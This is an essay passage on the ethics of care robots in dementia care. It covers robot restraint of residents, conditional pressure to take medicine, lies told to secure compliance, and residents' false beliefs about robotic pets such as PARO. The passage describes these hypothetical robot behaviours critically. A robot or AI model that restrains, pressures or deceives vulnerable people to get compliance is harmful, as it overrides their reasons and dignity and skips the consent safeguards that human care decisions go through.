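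Laakasuo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people generally found it unacceptable for a care robot to violate someone's autonomy. How unacceptable they found it depended on whether the robot repeated a request to take medicine or gave the medicine by force, and on whether the patient had acute schizophrenia or slightly impaired sight. Psychiatric staff sometimes restrain or sedate confused people who might hurt themselves, so few would say that restraint is always wrong.

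Adding up small risks over time can make restraint look reasonable when it isn't. Suppose a resident walks to the garden twice a day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling each time. Over a year of 730 walks, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.999⁷³⁰, or about 52%. A manager who sees that figure may want the robot to keep her indoors. But that would take away 730 walks to prevent, on average, less than one fall, and the robot's log would record any falls but not the missed walks. If she understands the risk and wants to go out, keeping her indoors treats her as an object to be kept safe.

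A brief restraint that a person can end is easier to defend than a long one controlled by a robot. If a confused man heads for a busy road, the robot might stand in the gateway for a minute while a nurse runs to him. If it instead keeps his door locked all night, he may need to leave for a reason it hasn't detected, such as smoke in his room.

Holding someone is harder still for a robot. A nurse who grips a woman's wrist can feel her pull away, hear her say that it hurts, and let go. An engineer could design a robot's grip to open when the person pulls hard enough, but the robot would then keep holding the frailest people, who pull the least. A medication robot doesn't need to hold anyone, so its makers can avoid the problem by building it without the ability to do so.

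Less visible pressure can restrain a person too. If a robot tells a patient "I can't bring your tea until you've taken your tablet", she is no longer free to refuse in any useful sense, even though the robot has not touched her or lied to her. If it instead tells her openly that it will let the nurse know she has refused, the choice remains hers, although she may still resent it.

### Deceiving people with dementia

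Deception can override a patient's refusal without a struggle. If a woman believes that a robotic cat is alive, a carer might tell her the cat will be sad unless she takes her tablet. This gives her an invented reason to comply, so her own reason for refusing no longer plays a part. The lie disregards her reasons as clearly as hiding the tablet in her food would, whether a carer or a robot tells it. Staff sometimes give hidden medicine to people who lack capacity, after doctors and relatives have agreed to it and the decision has been recorded. A robot that improvised a lie would skip those safeguards.

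It is less clear what is wrong when nobody uses the false belief to get anything from her. Pet robots such as PARO, a robotic seal, and the cheaper Joy for All cats move and make sounds like animals, and some people with dementia take them for real ones. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) describes the argument that lifelike design deceives people, treats them as objects and disregards their dignity. Others reply that the motive and the consequences matter more, and that the robots can calm people and improve their mood.

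Koh and colleagues analysed interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Most called the robots realistic, and some thought residents would not accept them otherwise. One carer said of a resident with a robotic cat that "he is happy you know". Another described a woman so possessive of hers that she would not let other residents hold it, though some of them also thought it was real. The home tried to get more cats. Most participants saw such attachments as something to manage, not as wrong.

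These interviews show that many staff are at ease with pet robots, but they are weak evidence about residents' dignity. Koh and colleagues interviewed no residents or relatives, and only seven of the 22 participants had used a pet robot with residents. A resident's happiness with a robot doesn't show that her dignity is respected either. In two earlier studies that Koh and colleagues cite, a few relatives and staff feared that the robots "infantilised" people with dementia. A woman may be content with a toy seal and keep her own sense of dignity while visitors at the next table laugh at her and deny her the respect they owe her.

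Felber and colleagues ask whom such a deception harms, since it may mainly harm the carer who feels guilty about it. They also doubt that a real relationship is always worth more than a fake one, because some human carers are disrespectful or cruel. That is a reason to replace bad carers, and perhaps to tolerate a robotic cat in the meantime, but it does not make the deception harmless.

A resident's past should affect her care. A farmer's widow who always had a cat on her lap might have been glad to know she would have one at the end of her life, even a mechanical one. Another woman might have told her children that she would rather die than be given a doll. A resident's earlier wishes do not automatically decide what would be good for her now, but a home that never asks about them will treat both women the same way.

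False beliefs can also cause grief. If a robot cat's battery fails while it is on her lap, a woman who thinks the cat is alive may believe it has died. The staff must then tell her it was never alive, which she may not understand, or invent a second story to support the first. A home that gives residents these cats should at least decide beforehand what its staff will say.
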